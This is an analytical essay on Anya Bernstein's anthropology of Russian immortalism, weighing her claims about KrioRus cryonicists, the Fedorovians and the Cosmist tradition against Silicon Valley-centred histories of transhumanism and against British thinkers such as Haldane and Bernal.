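# Anya Bernstein's challenge to Silicon Valley-centred histories of transhumanism and superintelligence hopes

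## What does Bernstein dispute, and what does she claim instead?

Popular histories of the hope of abolishing death through science and technology tend to focus on Silicon Valley. Anya Bernstein, a professor of anthropology at Harvard University, starts her history in mid-nineteenth-century Russia and uses it to question how American the enterprise is. Her book *The Future of Immortality: Remaking Life and Death in Contemporary Russia* (2019) is about Russians who share this hope, including the owners of a cryonics company, people who hope to build robot bodies, biologists who study ageing, and a circle of Orthodox Christians who follow the nineteenth-century librarian Nikolai Fedorov.

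### The terms

Transhumanism is a movement to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. The British biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay. The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) points out in *Transhumanism* that Huxley wrote a good deal in the essay about "techniques of spiritual development" and nothing about machines.

Many transhumanists want to live forever, but transhumanism does not require it. Max More, a philosopher who co-founded the Californian transhumanist group known as the Extropians, argues in *Transhumanism does not require immortality* that transhumanism is compatible with immortality but can do without it. Conversely, some people who want to end death are not transhumanists. Bernstein therefore uses a broader word, "immortalism", for all projects to end death, which lets her include the Fedorovians, Fedorov's present-day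 followers. The word was already in use in the late 1980s, when More was writing a column called "Immortalist Philosophy" for *Cryonics* magazine.

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after legal death in the hope that future science can revive them. Mind uploading, which is still hypothetical, would transfer or copy a person's mind from the brain to another medium, such as a computer. As Farman explains the reasoning behind uploading, all matter, including brains, consists of information or can at least be represented as information. On this view, human minds are one stage in a long growth of complexity, and there is no reason they should be the last. Since computers can copy and alter information, a computer could in principle carry a mind. Critics dispute several steps in this reasoning. The philosopher John Searle, for example, objected that more computing power is not the same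 as consciousness.

The same reasoning leads to superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. It also leads to the Singularity, a predicted point at which technology, usually self-improving AI, changes the world so much that no one can forecast what follows. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, introduced that idea in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it famous in 2005. Transhumanists often want all of these things, but someone could hope to defeat death through medicine alone and have no interest in thinking machines.

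### The California-centred account

*Only Human*, The New Republic's review of Mark O'Connell's book of reportage about transhumanists, *To Be a Machine*, calls transhumanism "a distinctly Californian project", though the reviewer concedes in the same sentence that transhumanists "dot the globe". So the claim is that what they want, and the way they want it, is Californian wherever they live. The reviewer argues partly from temperament, since California has a long record of exercise crazes, faddish diets and self-improvement programmes, and wanting to live forever looks like an extension of these. The reviewer also cites the Extropians, whom *Wired* profiled in 1994, Google's appointment of Kurzweil in 2012, and the $750 million that Google's co-founder Larry Page put into the anti-ageing company Calico.

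Scholars give a more careful version of this history. Farman writes that transhumanism has "primarily taken shape as an American secular scientific project", with growing reach abroad. In this account, it became a movement in 1980s California around the Iranian-born futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, and More, who arrived at the University of Southern California in 1988. Free-market libertarianism was part of the movement. Farman notes that Bernstein found a more collective and kin-based form in Russia, but this account, published three years after her book, still treats Russia as a variant of an American project.

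The movement's own histories begin before the Extropians, but they still run from Western Europe to the United States. Bostrom, in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, quotes Benjamin Franklin's wish to be preserved in a cask of Madeira so that he could see America a hundred years later. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* traces the movement's roots to Enlightenment humanism.

Bernstein came to the subject through cryonics. She told Kuchinov in *Anya Bernstein*, an interview for the magazine *Sreda*, that while preparing a course on death at the University of Michigan she read an article by an American medical anthropologist who explained cryonics as a typically American practice. She does not name the article, but her description fits Tiffany Romain's *Extreme Life Extension* (2010) on every point, and Romain is almost certainly the author she means.

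Romain did most of the research between 2001 and 2004, including a period living and working at Alcor, a cryonics company in Arizona. Members pay annual dues and arrange a lump sum, which at the time was between $28,000 and $150,000, depending on the company and whether it would store the whole body or only the head. Most cover the lump sum with a life insurance policy that names the company as beneficiary. Cryonicists talk about insurance and investment, and Romain took this language literally, treating cryonics as an investment in which people store their bodies in the hope of gaining more time.

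Romain also found that cryonicists shared political views. They trusted the free market and wanted sovereignty over their own bodies, to the point of carrying cards that claimed a religious objection to autopsy. Many thought children diverted resources from the self. At a potluck in the San Francisco Bay Area, one man reminded Romain that the typical cryonicist was a male computer programmer, and everyone laughed when someone else shouted "And a Libertarian!"

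At least 90 percent of the roughly 1,800 cryonicists lived in the United States in 2009, which supported this hypothesis. But Romain also noted an exception, the company KrioRus, which opened outside Moscow in 2006. Bernstein, who had found the hypothesis convincing, visited KrioRus in the summer of 2013, and one of the first things its cryonicists told her was to include the Fedorovians in her research. She concluded that the hypothesis was "not entirely correct", because in Russia she heard people talk about kinship and care, when the article had led her to expect talk of investment.

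Bernstein denies that cryonics must be a product of libertarianism just because Americans freeze themselves for libertarian reasons. Nothing she told Kuchinov contradicts Romain's picture of American cryonicists. But one well-studied exception is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't follow, even if nine in ten cryonicists are American.

Bernstein also objects to calling transhumanism a techno-religion or a secular eschatology (a non-religious account of the end or final goal of history), a habit she finds mostly among American researchers. She grants that all these motifs are present in Russia, but considers the label too coarse for a scene in which convinced atheists and practising Orthodox Christians pursue overlapping aims and argue constantly about what divides them.

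### Fedorov's common cause

Fedorov (1829–1903) worked as a librarian in Moscow and published little. After his death, followers published his writings as *The Philosophy of the Common Cause*. The common cause is his project of uniting humanity to resurrect all the dead through science.

Fedorov believed that the living owe their parents a debt for the life they were given. He thought it a moral scandal that sons inherit the world, bury their fathers and carry on, though most people call this succession of generations natural, or even progress. In his view, people could repay the debt only by bringing their parents back to life, and mourning or monuments were not enough.

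Fedorov gave science a role in resurrection because he regarded death as the work of blind natural forces that people had not yet learned to govern. He therefore saw resurrection as a task that God had left to human beings. They would have to find and reassemble the scattered particles of their ancestors' bodies. Each generation would restore its own parents, who would restore theirs, and so on back to the first humans. Bernstein's curriculum vitae (2026) lists a forthcoming article called "To Give Birth to Parents", a title that captures this reversal.

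If everyone who had ever lived were resurrected, the earth would soon run out of room and food, so Fedorov proposed settling other planets. Later writers used the name Russian Cosmism for a group of Russian thinkers who linked immortality with space settlement in this way, including Fedorov and the rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky.

The common cause also includes everyone. Fedorov believed that humanity could avoid the Last Judgment if it took up the work. As Bernstein explained to Kuchinov, he also believed that everyone would receive immortality at once. People regularly ask the Fedorovians whether this includes Hitler. Svetlana Semenova, who edited the first scholarly collections of Fedorov's works, answered that resurrection would transfigure him, and that a Hitler who repented would be a completely different person. She turned down cryonics for herself because she did not want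 to come back with "a handful of chosen ones".

Romain's cryonicists see a longer life as something a person buys for himself, while Fedorov sees it as something the living owe to other people. Theories of self-investment cannot explain that obligation, which is why the Fedorovians matter so much to Bernstein's case. She also describes Fedorov's thought as a paradoxical mix of ultra-reactionary and ultra-progressive ideas, and admits that both his admirers and she herself play down the reactionary part.

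### The thesis and its limits

In the introduction to *The Future of Immortality*, Bernstein argues that technologically enabled immortality was a consistent theme across Russian intellectual circles from the mid-nineteenth century. She finds no comparable consistency elsewhere until at least the 1960s.

Bernstein's claim is heavily qualified. Immortality must be technologically enabled, so heaven and reincarnation do not count. It must also be a consistent theme across circles, so a lone forerunner does not count. Franklin's cask of Madeira is evidence only that one man had the wish. The book's description on her Harvard University faculty page, *Anya Bernstein*, also emphasises breadth with the phrase "an uncommonly wide range of actors".

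The 1960s are a sensible cutoff for the claim, because Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, published his manifesto for cryonics early in that decade, and its practitioners froze their first two people in 1966 and 1967. Britain between the wars is a better place to look for evidence against the claim. Huxley, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal moved in the same scientific circles, and Bernal was writing about disembodied brains in 1929. Whether their ideas amount to a consistent theme or just the shared interests of a few friends is a matter of judgement.

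Bernstein does not give transhumanism a point of origin. She claims neither that it began in Russia nor that Californians got it from Fedorov, and readers who miss either disclaimer will misread her argument. By contrast, New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* calls Silicon Valley "ground zero" of the present quest but places the "genesis" of transhumanism in Fedorov's "little hovel", which replaces one birthplace with another. To show that Californians got their ideas from Fedorov, a historian would need to find translations, letters and American readers of his work. Bernstein's thesis does not depend on such evidence, and would hold even if no one in California had heard of him.

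She also does not say that technofuturism is characteristically Russian. She told Kuchinov that she did not want to exoticise the country or credit it with a "radical alterity". Reviewers have exoticised it anyway, some by attributing the Russian interest in immortality to high mortality and falling birth rates, another by attributing it to the hardness of Russian life. She complains that they passed these opinions off as her arguments.

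This second disclaimer is harder to maintain. In the same interview she says that Russian thought has kept the "ends" and "goals" of history constantly at centre stage, and that transhumanism is the latest reflection of this. A preoccupation that lasts a century and a half starts to look like a national trait. The two statements are compatible if she means a tradition that particular writers began, particular readers kept up, and people elsewhere could also have built. That seems the fairest reading, though a careless reader could easily conclude that she is describing a "Russian soul".

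As worded, Bernstein's thesis is about ending death, not machine superintelligence. It does not imply that Russians were also the first to hope for superhuman machines.

### Theory from the second world

Bernstein also had a theoretical aim, modelled on the "theory from the south" of the anthropologists Jean and John Comaroff. The Comaroffs argued that Africa and other parts of the global south often meet the effects of world capitalism first, so scholars should look there for what is coming to Europe and America instead of treating the south as a latecomer. Bernstein wanted to do the same from the "second world", the Cold War name for the socialist bloc. She told Kuchinov that this meant taking a country that seems peripheral to the emergence of new technologies, watching how a global movement such as transhumanism grows there, and asking whether it perhaps anticipates what happens in the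 rest of the world.

Bernstein's "perhaps" is an important qualification. Her examples are dialectical materialism, biology outside the Darwinian mainstream, and theories that give cooperation a larger part in evolution. She says these set the tone for Cosmism and Russian transhumanism and that thinkers elsewhere are now rediscovering them, though she claims only that such topics have begun to arouse interest. A revival of interest in cooperation among biologists would not mean that American immortalists are heading where the Russians went. The plan gives a good reason to study Moscow on its own terms, but its forecast is still a hunch.

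Bernstein speaks of immortalisms in the plural because she does not treat California's version as the standard that other countries copy well or badly. Even within Russia, some people want simply to go on as they are, while others hope to leave their protein bodies behind and travel the universe as rays of light. In *Freeze, die, come to life*, Bernstein (2015) traced such disagreements to different assumptions about what a human being is.

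Her other reason for using the plural is that much remains unknown. "We don't know what is happening in Japan, Korea, India, or Brazil," she told Kuchinov, adding that it is also unknown whether Afrofuturism, the Black tradition of speculative art and thought, has its own immortalism. If cryonics takes hold in Korea or Japan, she expects it may look quite different again.

Bernstein finds the theme nowhere else before the 1960s, but this claim can safely be applied only to the places that scholars have examined, chiefly the United States and Europe. A historian of Japanese or Indian science could still overturn it. Her later project with the anthropologist Annelin Eriksen, the University of Bergen's *Human Futures*, will not settle the matter because it consists of six ethnographic case studies and again compares Russia with the United States.

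## Is Russian immortalism really different from the American kind?

In autumn 2012 a few dozen people met by the Karl Marx statue in Moscow for a Rally for Radical Life Extension. Bernstein opens her book with this scene, and The Nation's review, *The Strange and Often Radical Pursuit of Immortality in Russia*, quotes her description. People held posters reading "Old People Should Live" and "I Want to Be a GMO", and a young man circled the monument on an electric unicycle. Anastasia Gacheva, Svetlana Semenova's daughter and now the leading Fedorovian, told the crowd that communism had failed because people die. "Mortal man cannot be made happy," she said. Valerija Pride, the director of KrioRus, also spoke. Gacheva is an Orthodox Christian and Pride a militant atheist, but they are friendly and regularly exchange ideas.

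Moscow's transhumanists want to organise the way patients do. Bernstein told Kuchinov that they say everyone is terminally ill with ageing, and that they admire the AIDS activists of the 1980s, who pushed governments and drug companies into developing treatments. Bernstein discusses this as biosociality, the anthropologist Paul Rabinow's term for a community that forms around a shared biological condition. This way of organising hardly sets the Russians apart, since the American article she started from used the same term for American cryonicists.

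### The fieldwork

Bernstein spent about a year and a half doing participant observation with transhumanists, which meant joining in their lives and talking to them at length. She also followed the Fedorovians. Once, the Fedorovians taught the transhumanists to pronounce "apocatastasis", the word for the Christian doctrine that everyone will be saved, even the Devil. Bernstein practised it in chorus with the others, including Danila Medvedev, a co-founder of KrioRus and an "absolute atheist", and after about fifteen minutes they could all say it. She thinks the two groups depend on each other, however often they fall out, because they have no one else to talk to.

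Fieldwork is good at showing how people explain what they do and whom they argue with. It is much worse at showing how common a view is, especially in a scene this small. KrioRus froze five people in 2014, nine in 2015 and two in 2016, according to Vechnaya Molodost (2017), a Russian website about longevity. Fieldwork also cannot test a forecast. The anthropologist Jon Bialecki points out in *Can Anthropology Look to the Future?*, published by Public Books, that a fieldworker can only be with people in the present, even when those people talk mostly about the future.

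The comparison has less evidence on the American side. Bernstein mentions American cryonics only in passing, as The Nation notes, and the article she started from draws on research done roughly a decade before her own. Some of the apparent differences between the two countries may therefore reflect when the research was done.

### A grandmother's brain

Lidia Fedorenko, a retired mathematics teacher from St Petersburg, had a stroke at 79 and died a week later. Her grandson Daniil had told her about the Cryonics Institute in Michigan, and she had willed him her brain. The Moscow Times' *Frozen Brains Awaiting Their Resurrection Day* describes what he did next. KrioRus did not exist yet, and her death was too sudden for him to send her body to America, so the institute sent Medvedev, then its representative in Russia, to help. She died on a Friday evening, and the shops were shut the next day,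 so the two men could not buy the chemicals they needed. They asked a morgue employee to remove the brain and put it in dry ice. Daniil kept it in his grandmother's old bedroom for seven months, repacking it in fresh ice every four or five days.

Fedorenko's cryopreservation can easily be described as an investment in herself. Her grandson said she wanted to live another 200 to 300 years, and she arranged the preservation before she died. He expected her to choose her own new body when she came back. She was risking a brain she could no longer use for a small chance of a much longer life, which is how American cryonicists describe the choice.

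Bernstein calls cryonics at KrioRus "a form of long-term and intergenerational caregiving", in which people entrust their bodies to the firm and to later generations. If cryonics works, the living will have done roughly what Fedorov said they owed their ancestors. Self-investment explains Lidia Fedorenko's wish to be frozen, but not the seven months her grandson spent looking after her brain.

Both descriptions can be true of the same case, because the patient can be investing while the relative is caring. A better test would be to compare how many patients at KrioRus and at the American companies signed their own contracts, and how many had relatives who decided for them. The earliest cases favour Bernstein. The other brain in KrioRus's first storage vat belonged to a Moscow businessman's father, and in 2008 Pride froze her own mother. Bernstein told Kuchinov that people freeze relatives,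 and even pets, first.

### What the founders wanted

Accounts differ on when KrioRus was founded and, more importantly, why. The broadcaster RFE/RL says the Russian Transhumanist Movement founded it in 2005. The Nation gives 2006, and says Pride and her two co-founders, an economist and a biophysicist, mainly wanted to offer free or cheap cryonics for activists' relatives and pets. In the early Moscow Times report, the founders wanted a place for themselves and their families. Pride gives yet another account in ForkLog's *Inside Russia's cryonics industry*, an interview from when the firm was nearly twenty years old. It is much like a story an American founder could have told. She recalls a seminar in 2006 at which a group of enthusiasts realised that they wanted to freeze themselves too. They found American services too expensive and complicated, so eight of them registered a company.

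The firm has stayed small. Around the start of 2020, it held 40 animals and 71 human patients from 15 countries. Volunteers did most of the work, and the storage vats stood on a volunteer's dacha plot outside Moscow. In the later ForkLog interview, Pride said the firm had 106 human patients.

Russian cryonicists told Bernstein that freezing ought to be a state programme, like medical insurance, so that everyone could have it. They said circumstances had forced them to set up a commercial company, although ethically they should perhaps act otherwise. "No one in America says that," she told Kuchinov. According to The Moscow Times' *Brain Freeze Russian Firm Offers Path to Immortality for a Fee* (2020), Russians paid the company $36,000 for a whole body, almost four years' pay at the average salary of $760 a month.

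The wish for state provision is a real difference over who should pay, but someone could want the state to pay for freezing and still want it purely for himself. The American side is not a pure free market either. Many American life-extension groups have had long-running links with NASA and with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to an article on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study science and technology. Still, these research links are far from freezing everyone at public expense.

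Pride also talks about money much as an American cryonicist might. She told ForkLog that KrioRus is building a fund of property, shares and cryptocurrency to insure the company, and that patients' bequests will go into a trust to pay for their revival. But when asked what would happen if the firm went bankrupt, she said that its main guarantee was its clients, and that thousands of supporters would not let the project close. The fund makes Bernstein's contrast less sharp but does not refute her, because she claimed only that Russian cryonics "does not necessarily" use the language of insurance and investment.

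### Semenova's refusal

When Semenova was dying, KrioRus offered her free cryonic preservation. Bernstein told Kuchinov that Semenova refused it, but in The Nation's account her daughter, Gacheva, declined on her behalf, presumably knowing what her mother wanted. Semenova was not against cryonics in principle, but she would not take part until it was available to everyone.

None of the American cryonicists in Bernstein's starting article reasons like this. But Semenova was a Fedorovian, and the cryonicists who made the offer were willing to save people one at a time. Much of the difference between Russian and American immortalism comes from the Fedorovians, whom Bernstein includes by using the broader term "immortalism". Russian and American cryonicists differ less from each other.

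The Fedorovians have had some influence on other Russian immortalists, though. In the ForkLog interview, Pride cited Fedorov's goal of resurrecting everyone and said she personally believed even dictators deserved a second chance.

### Politics

The Fedorovians had the clearest political ideas of anyone Bernstein met. They want something like socialism with a religious purpose, and Gacheva speaks of something resembling Christian socialism. She values the friendship and mutual aid that the Soviet Union encouraged, but she does not defend the Soviet Union itself, whose censors made it hard for her parents to publish.

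The transhumanists had no comparable programme. In a year and a half, Bernstein heard nothing concrete from them about the political system they wanted. They argued that without research everyone now alive will certainly be dead within a hundred years, so avoiding death came first and the rest could wait. Bernstein sees some logic in this but also finds it politically naive. The transhumanists took for granted that there would always be electricity, servers to hold their digitised minds, and someone to pour in the liquid nitrogen. Their detachment is certainly not libertarianism, nor is it collectivism. Bernstein thinks it is typical of Russians in their thirties and forties, who consider themselves superfluous in politics.

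In 2017 some Russian immortalists suddenly began to criticise capitalism. Mikhail Batin, a businessman who had set up a foundation for life-extension research, and Alexey Turchin, its vice-president, argued that capitalism could not deliver immortality. They thought competition between drug companies would be pointless because it would come down to winning grants and laundering money. Batin had once told Bernstein that the social sciences were superfluous and only biology mattered. Now he defined transhumanism as a search for forms of cooperation, which she recognised as Fedorovian language.

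Bernstein was back in the United States by then, finishing her book and following the debate on Facebook, so her evidence for the change is what a few prominent people wrote online. It does not show how many others agreed. The complaint is also narrow. Batin and Turchin object that capitalism is bad at producing immortality, and Bernstein says they talk much less about whether the resulting world would be unjust, so a libertarian could share their goal and disagree only about the means.

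America has left-wing transhumanists too. Bernstein explains that they call themselves technoprogressives to separate themselves from the word "transhumanism", which has become closely tied to libertarianism there. The French transhumanist association is called Technoprog. Left-wing transhumanism can therefore arise without Fedorov's influence or a Soviet past. But libertarians are unusual among Russian transhumanists, so Russia and America differ in which politics is the norm.

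### The Nation's objection

The Nation's reviewer calls Bernstein's argument about caregiving "somewhat shaky". The reviewer writes that American cryonics has also concentrated on preserving relatives, especially parents, and that anyone who agrees to be frozen has to trust future generations.

The review gives no figures for American relatives, but the article Bernstein started from partly supports the point. Fewer than a quarter of Alcor's members were women, and most of those were the wives, partners, daughters or mothers of a man who had joined first. Staff sometimes hung patients' photographs on the walls as a reminder that these were friends and relatives they might meet again. But most American cryonicists were childless, so few could expect their own descendants to look after them.

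The point about trust is hard to deny, because people who are frozen depend on others to keep topping up the liquid nitrogen. Even American cryonicists joke that you can't freeze yourself.

Bernstein does not mention the review in her interview with Kuchinov, but some of what she says there could answer it. She grants that Russian and American cryonics have something in common, but says that cryonics is "culturally conditioned in different ways everywhere", which makes the American version as local as the Russian one. Her point supports well the claim that the two groups talk about cryonics differently. Both rely on people not yet born, but the Americans talk about this in terms of insurance policies and premiums, and the Russians in terms of family. Her point supports less well the claim, attributed to her by The Nation, that KrioRus is "profoundly different" from the more profit-oriented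 American companies. American cryonics attracted few outside investors in the 2000s and was unlikely to make anyone a profit.

Bernstein also replies that she is not trying to exoticise Russia, though some cryonicists do. Yury Pichugin, a Soviet-trained cryobiologist who moved to the Cryonics Institute, told The Moscow Times that Russians have a more communal mindset than Americans, which makes them more inclined to cryonics. At the time, KrioRus was storing two brains, while there were 150 frozen bodies in the United States. Remarks like Pichugin's are evidence of how some Russians see themselves, but it would be a mistake to read them as evidence of what Russians are like.

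The Research Council of Norway describes Bernstein's later project with Annelin Eriksen as a study of kinship among people pursuing immortality in both Russia and the United States. Bernstein (2026) also lists an unfinished article on "the Cryonic Bond Across Species" in her curriculum vitae. She partly answers the reviewer's objection by treating kinship in America as an open question.

### Farman's Americans

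Bialecki, reviewing Bernstein's book together with Farman's *On Not Dying* (2020), concludes that "different nationalities dream different futures." Farman studies American transhumanists, many of them on the fringes of Silicon Valley. They distrust religion, but their belief that everything is information gives their materialism an unintended spiritual quality. According to Bialecki, the Russians are often openly spiritual, and they want to restore the past as much as transform the future. Many reject the individualism common among the Americans. Farman's transhumanists often confuse "American" with "human", whereas the Russians want a specifically Russian project that would bring back the prestige of the Sputnik era.

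This comparison is stronger than one based only on the Moscow material because Farman spent a long time with the Americans he describes. However, Bialecki is not a fully independent judge, since the University of Bergen lists both him and Farman on the advisory board of Bernstein and Eriksen's project.

The Russian wish to restore the past seems to be the best-supported difference, since the American cryonicists in Bernstein's starting article looked back mainly to measure progress. The label "collectivist" is harder to apply. Russian transhumanists rejected NeuroNet, a plan to link human minds into a collective consciousness, and Bernstein attributes this to a Christian attachment to the unique person that survives even among atheists. She told Kuchinov that her book discusses the differences from Silicon Valley without using labels such as "spiritual" and "collectivist".

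### Cryonics elsewhere

Krüger (2010), in *The Suspension of Death*, uses American funeral culture rather than libertarianism to explain how cryonics could emerge in the United States and why it stayed small. Funeral customs also affect Russian cryonics. In Orthodox tradition the soul leaves the body forty days after death, so many believers find storing corpses appalling, and some of KrioRus's neighbours feared an invasion of zombies. Clients who freeze only the brain can bury the body, with the signs of the operation concealed, and avoid a quarrel with relatives and priests. Bernstein's view predicts this sort of local variation.

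Cryonics organisations have since appeared in China, Germany and Australia, so Bernstein's expectation that the practice will differ from country to country is becoming testable. New organisations may copy existing ones, though, so their existence alone doesn't confirm it. Medvedev told Vechnaya Molodost that Russian cryonicists took the word "patient" from the Americans, who find it easier to sell the idea of not dying than resurrection. KrioRus also receives bodies from China, Japan, Australia and the United States, so a firm's location is a poor guide to its patients' culture.

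Eriksen and Bernstein's own findings suggest that cryonicists may be growing more alike. In a project summary for the Research Council of Norway, they report that interest in cryonics, now often called biostasis, is rising and that its organisations are recruiting young people. They connect this with Silicon Valley's technology economy, the anti-ageing industry and a "new rationalist" movement that gathers on websites such as LessWrong. People in Berlin and Moscow can read the same websites, and those who discover cryonics there may have been influenced little by Fedorov or by American life insurance.

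The case of one recent KrioRus patient suggests that the older ties can survive this. The firm stores the brain of Igor, whom ForkLog calls a pioneer of effective altruism, an international movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. An AI program now imitates him using his archive. His mother regularly messages it with her news and sometimes scolds it.

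## Does the historical record support an earlier Russian history?

### Three separate claims

Writers on Russia and transhumanism often conflate three claims. The priority claim is that Russians were the first group of people, rather than isolated individuals, to hope that technology would end death. The independence claim is that Russians and Californians came to similar ideas separately. The transmission claim is that Russian ideas travelled to California and shaped what people there wanted.

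Claims of priority, independence and transmission require different evidence. To establish priority, a historian needs dated texts from several Russian circles and a search of other countries thorough enough that finding no earlier texts would count as evidence. To establish independence, the historian has to explain where each side got its ideas. To establish transmission, the historian needs evidence of contact, such as a record of a meeting or a Californian's account of where he read the idea. Resemblance can't distinguish independence from transmission, because one would expect it in either case.

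Bernstein claims that Russian thinkers had these ideas first, but she has said plainly that she does not claim Silicon Valley got them from Russia. Popular writers tend to claim more than she does, with much less evidence.

### What a 1932 bibliography can prove

Bernstein uses an argument from Peter Wiles, a British economist who specialised in communist countries, to show that the idea of physical immortality through science was missing outside Russia. In 1965 Wiles pointed to a 1932 dissertation on immortality by the American philosopher Corliss Lamont. Lamont listed more than two thousand titles but left out physical immortality based on science. Bernstein takes this as a sign of how little attention Western thinkers had paid to the idea.

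It is good evidence about Western scholars. Someone who has collected two thousand titles on a subject knows roughly what his colleagues consider part of it, and in 1932 they evidently didn't include living forever by scientific means.

Lamont's list is weak evidence that nobody in the West had thought of the idea. The physicist J. D. Bernal described near-immortal beings produced by surgery and electrical engineering in a book published in 1929. If Wiles was right about the list, Lamont missed Bernal's book. Such an idea was most likely to appear in scientists' speculative essays and magazine stories, where a philosopher compiling a bibliography on immortality had little reason to look.

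A worse problem is that if Lamont listed nothing on science-based physical immortality, he also left out Fedorov, whose followers had begun printing his work in 1906. The same reasoning would imply that Russians had never had the idea either, so Lamont's omission cannot show that they had it first. Bernstein's claim has to rest on the Russian texts themselves and on a direct look at the most likely rivals.

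### The Russian evidence

Fedorov worked out his ideas in the nineteenth century, but few people could read them. *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* (Siddiqi, 2016) reports that Fedorov's disciples printed 480 copies of the first volume and gave them away to interested intellectuals. Tolstoy and Dostoevsky knew of his ideas and admired them. This evidence concerns one librarian and his listeners, and evidence that several circles shared the theme comes mostly from after 1900.

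Porfiry Bakhmetyev (1860–1913), a Russian physicist who spent much of his career in Bulgaria, studied anabiosis, or suspended animation, in the laboratory. He measured the temperature of insects as he cooled them and found that their body fluids could cool to well below freezing point before turning to ice. He thought an animal could recover after its life processes had stopped. He later tried the same experiments with bats. Bakhmetyev was trying to pause life in living animals, whereas cryonicists freeze people who are legally dead. His work offered immortalists a possible technique, but this doesn't show that he was an immortalist himself.

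Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) was a nearly deaf schoolteacher in the provincial town of Kaluga who published the basic mathematics of space rockets in 1903. He wrote far more about philosophy than about rockets. Hagemeister (2021), in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, quotes a 1911 passage in which Tsiolkovsky argues that human intelligence will advance for ever and that humanity will therefore certainly achieve immortality. He expected people to leave the earth, breed selectively and rebuild their bodies for life in space. He also wanted them to eliminate animals, most plants and any humans he considered defective, and compared this to a gardener pulling up weeds.

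Tsiolkovsky thought the perfected race would eventually shed its bodies and become a kind of radiation. This part of his philosophy sounds most like modern transhumanism, but its most quotable wording is second-hand. Hagemeister takes it from conversations recorded by the scientist Alexander Chizhevsky and first printed in 1977, more than forty years after Tsiolkovsky's death. A later edition differs substantially from the 1977 text.

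Tsiolkovsky also believed that people are in a sense already immortal. He held that every atom is alive and can feel when it belongs to a plant or animal, and that death only scatters atoms, which will later join happier beings. On this view death is an illusion, so technology does not need to abolish it. The poet Nikolai Zabolotsky, a keen reader of Tsiolkovsky's pamphlets, objected that the immortality of matter would not satisfy anyone who wanted to survive as an individual. Only Tsiolkovsky's future radiant race meets Bernstein's condition that technology must bring about immortality.

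In *Red Star* (1908), a novel by the early Bolshevik Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian revolutionary visits communist Martians who regularly exchange blood, which lengthens their lives and evens out differences in health. Bogdanov called this ideal "physiological collectivism", and in the 1920s he began experimenting with transfusions himself. According to The Nation, he died after exchanging blood with a student who had tuberculosis. Bogdanov wanted longer and more equal lives, a more modest aim than ending death.

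The Biocosmists, a group of anarchist writers and artists who organised around 1920, demanded immortality outright. By 1922 they were publishing two journals, *Biokosmist* and *Bessmertie* ("Immortality"), filled mostly with poems against death. The group soon fell apart. *No Man's Space*, Simakova's (2016) essay on cosmism and art, reports the fates of two of the group's leading figures. The Soviet state shot Alexander Yaroslavsky in 1930 and sent Alexander Svyatogor to the camps in 1937, where he died.

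When Lenin died in January 1924, the Biocosmists announced that they would begin a programme to resurrect him. The government was meanwhile preserving his body, and people have wondered ever since whether anyone in charge also hoped to resurrect him. They usually point to Leonid Krasin, a Bolshevik engineer who helped organise the preservation and who had said at a colleague's funeral in 1921 that science would one day bring great men back to life. Bernstein is agnostic about whether Lenin was preserved for resurrection, which seems right. Krasin's speech is evidence that one official took resurrection seriously, but the party also had an obvious political use for a body that people could visit.

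Bernstein's phrase "consistent theme" is a reasonable description for roughly 1900 to 1930, when the theme's supporters included a rocket theorist, a Bolshevik novelist, a group of anarchists and a small circle of Fedorov's followers around the poet Alexander Gorsky. Her claim about the half-century before that depends heavily on Fedorov.

### Was there a Cosmist school?

Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky never called themselves Russian Cosmists. Siddiqi dates the phrase to about 1970 and thinks it first appeared in print in a Soviet encyclopaedia article on the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. Later in the 1970s, Svetlana Semenova and a few other philosophers began using it for Fedorov's ideas. Other writers followed, and by the 1990s they had assembled a lineage of Cosmists, treating similarities between these men's writings as proof of an early twentieth-century movement. Siddiqi calls the result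 an "invented tradition". The German historian Hagemeister, whose work on the subject Siddiqi considers the best in Europe or America, writes of "so-called" Russian cosmism.

The story of Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky shows how the lineage was embellished. Simakova repeats a common story that the young Tsiolkovsky spent hours talking with Fedorov at the library. Siddiqi checked Tsiolkovsky's handwritten autobiography and found that Tsiolkovsky wrote only that he had "noticed" a library employee, which editors changed to "met". In 1911, Tsiolkovsky credited Jules Verne with giving him the idea of using rockets to explore space. Siddiqi thinks Tsiolkovsky probably heard of Fedorov's philosophy later in life, but Tsiolkovsky does not mention it in any of his works. Outside the small circle of Fedorov's followers, the other immortality-seekers of the 1920s did not cite Fedorov as an influence either.

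Alexandrov defends cosmism in *The concept of Russian cosmism by Michael Hagemeister*, objecting that Hagemeister makes the subject too political, since the leading cosmists had no common programme and often held opposite views. This fairly answers the charge that cosmism is a political ideology, but it makes the cosmists look even less like a school. A sympathetic text from the art journal e-flux also calls the name "a contested label".

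People who didn't cite one another, and in many cases had probably never read one another, were not a school in any useful sense. This lack of contact is a stronger objection than the late name, which proves little because historians often name movements long after the event.

This does little to weaken Bernstein's claim of Russian priority. If several Russians reached the same hope without learning it from Fedorov, the hope must have been fairly widespread, as she says. Their independence is harder to reconcile with a continuous tradition running from Fedorov to the present, which some of her remarks about Russian thought suggest.

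Bernstein's informants are also not neutral sources on this history. Semenova did much to build the Cosmist lineage, so when her daughter Gacheva describes the Fedorovians' intellectual ancestors, she is partly describing her family's work.

### The British rivals

In *Cosmos-Politanism*, the political theorists Bell and Taillandier trace what transhumanists have wanted for world politics over the past century. They begin in Britain after the First World War with the socialist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and Bernal.

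Haldane predicted in *Daedalus* (1924) that biologists would take control of evolution and grow embryos outside the womb. Three years later he published "The Last Judgment", a history of humanity as told by its descendants on Venus forty million years from now. In it, people of the year five million have got rid of illness and pain and live for three thousand years.

Bernal imagined a bolder future in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). People begin life in a factory and spend between 60 and 120 years in ordinary bodies, occupied with dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons then replace their organs with artificial parts. Eventually engineers connect the brains electrically into a compound being, which hardly ever dies because it takes in new members as old ones wear out. Bernal thought the self would continue through these changes.

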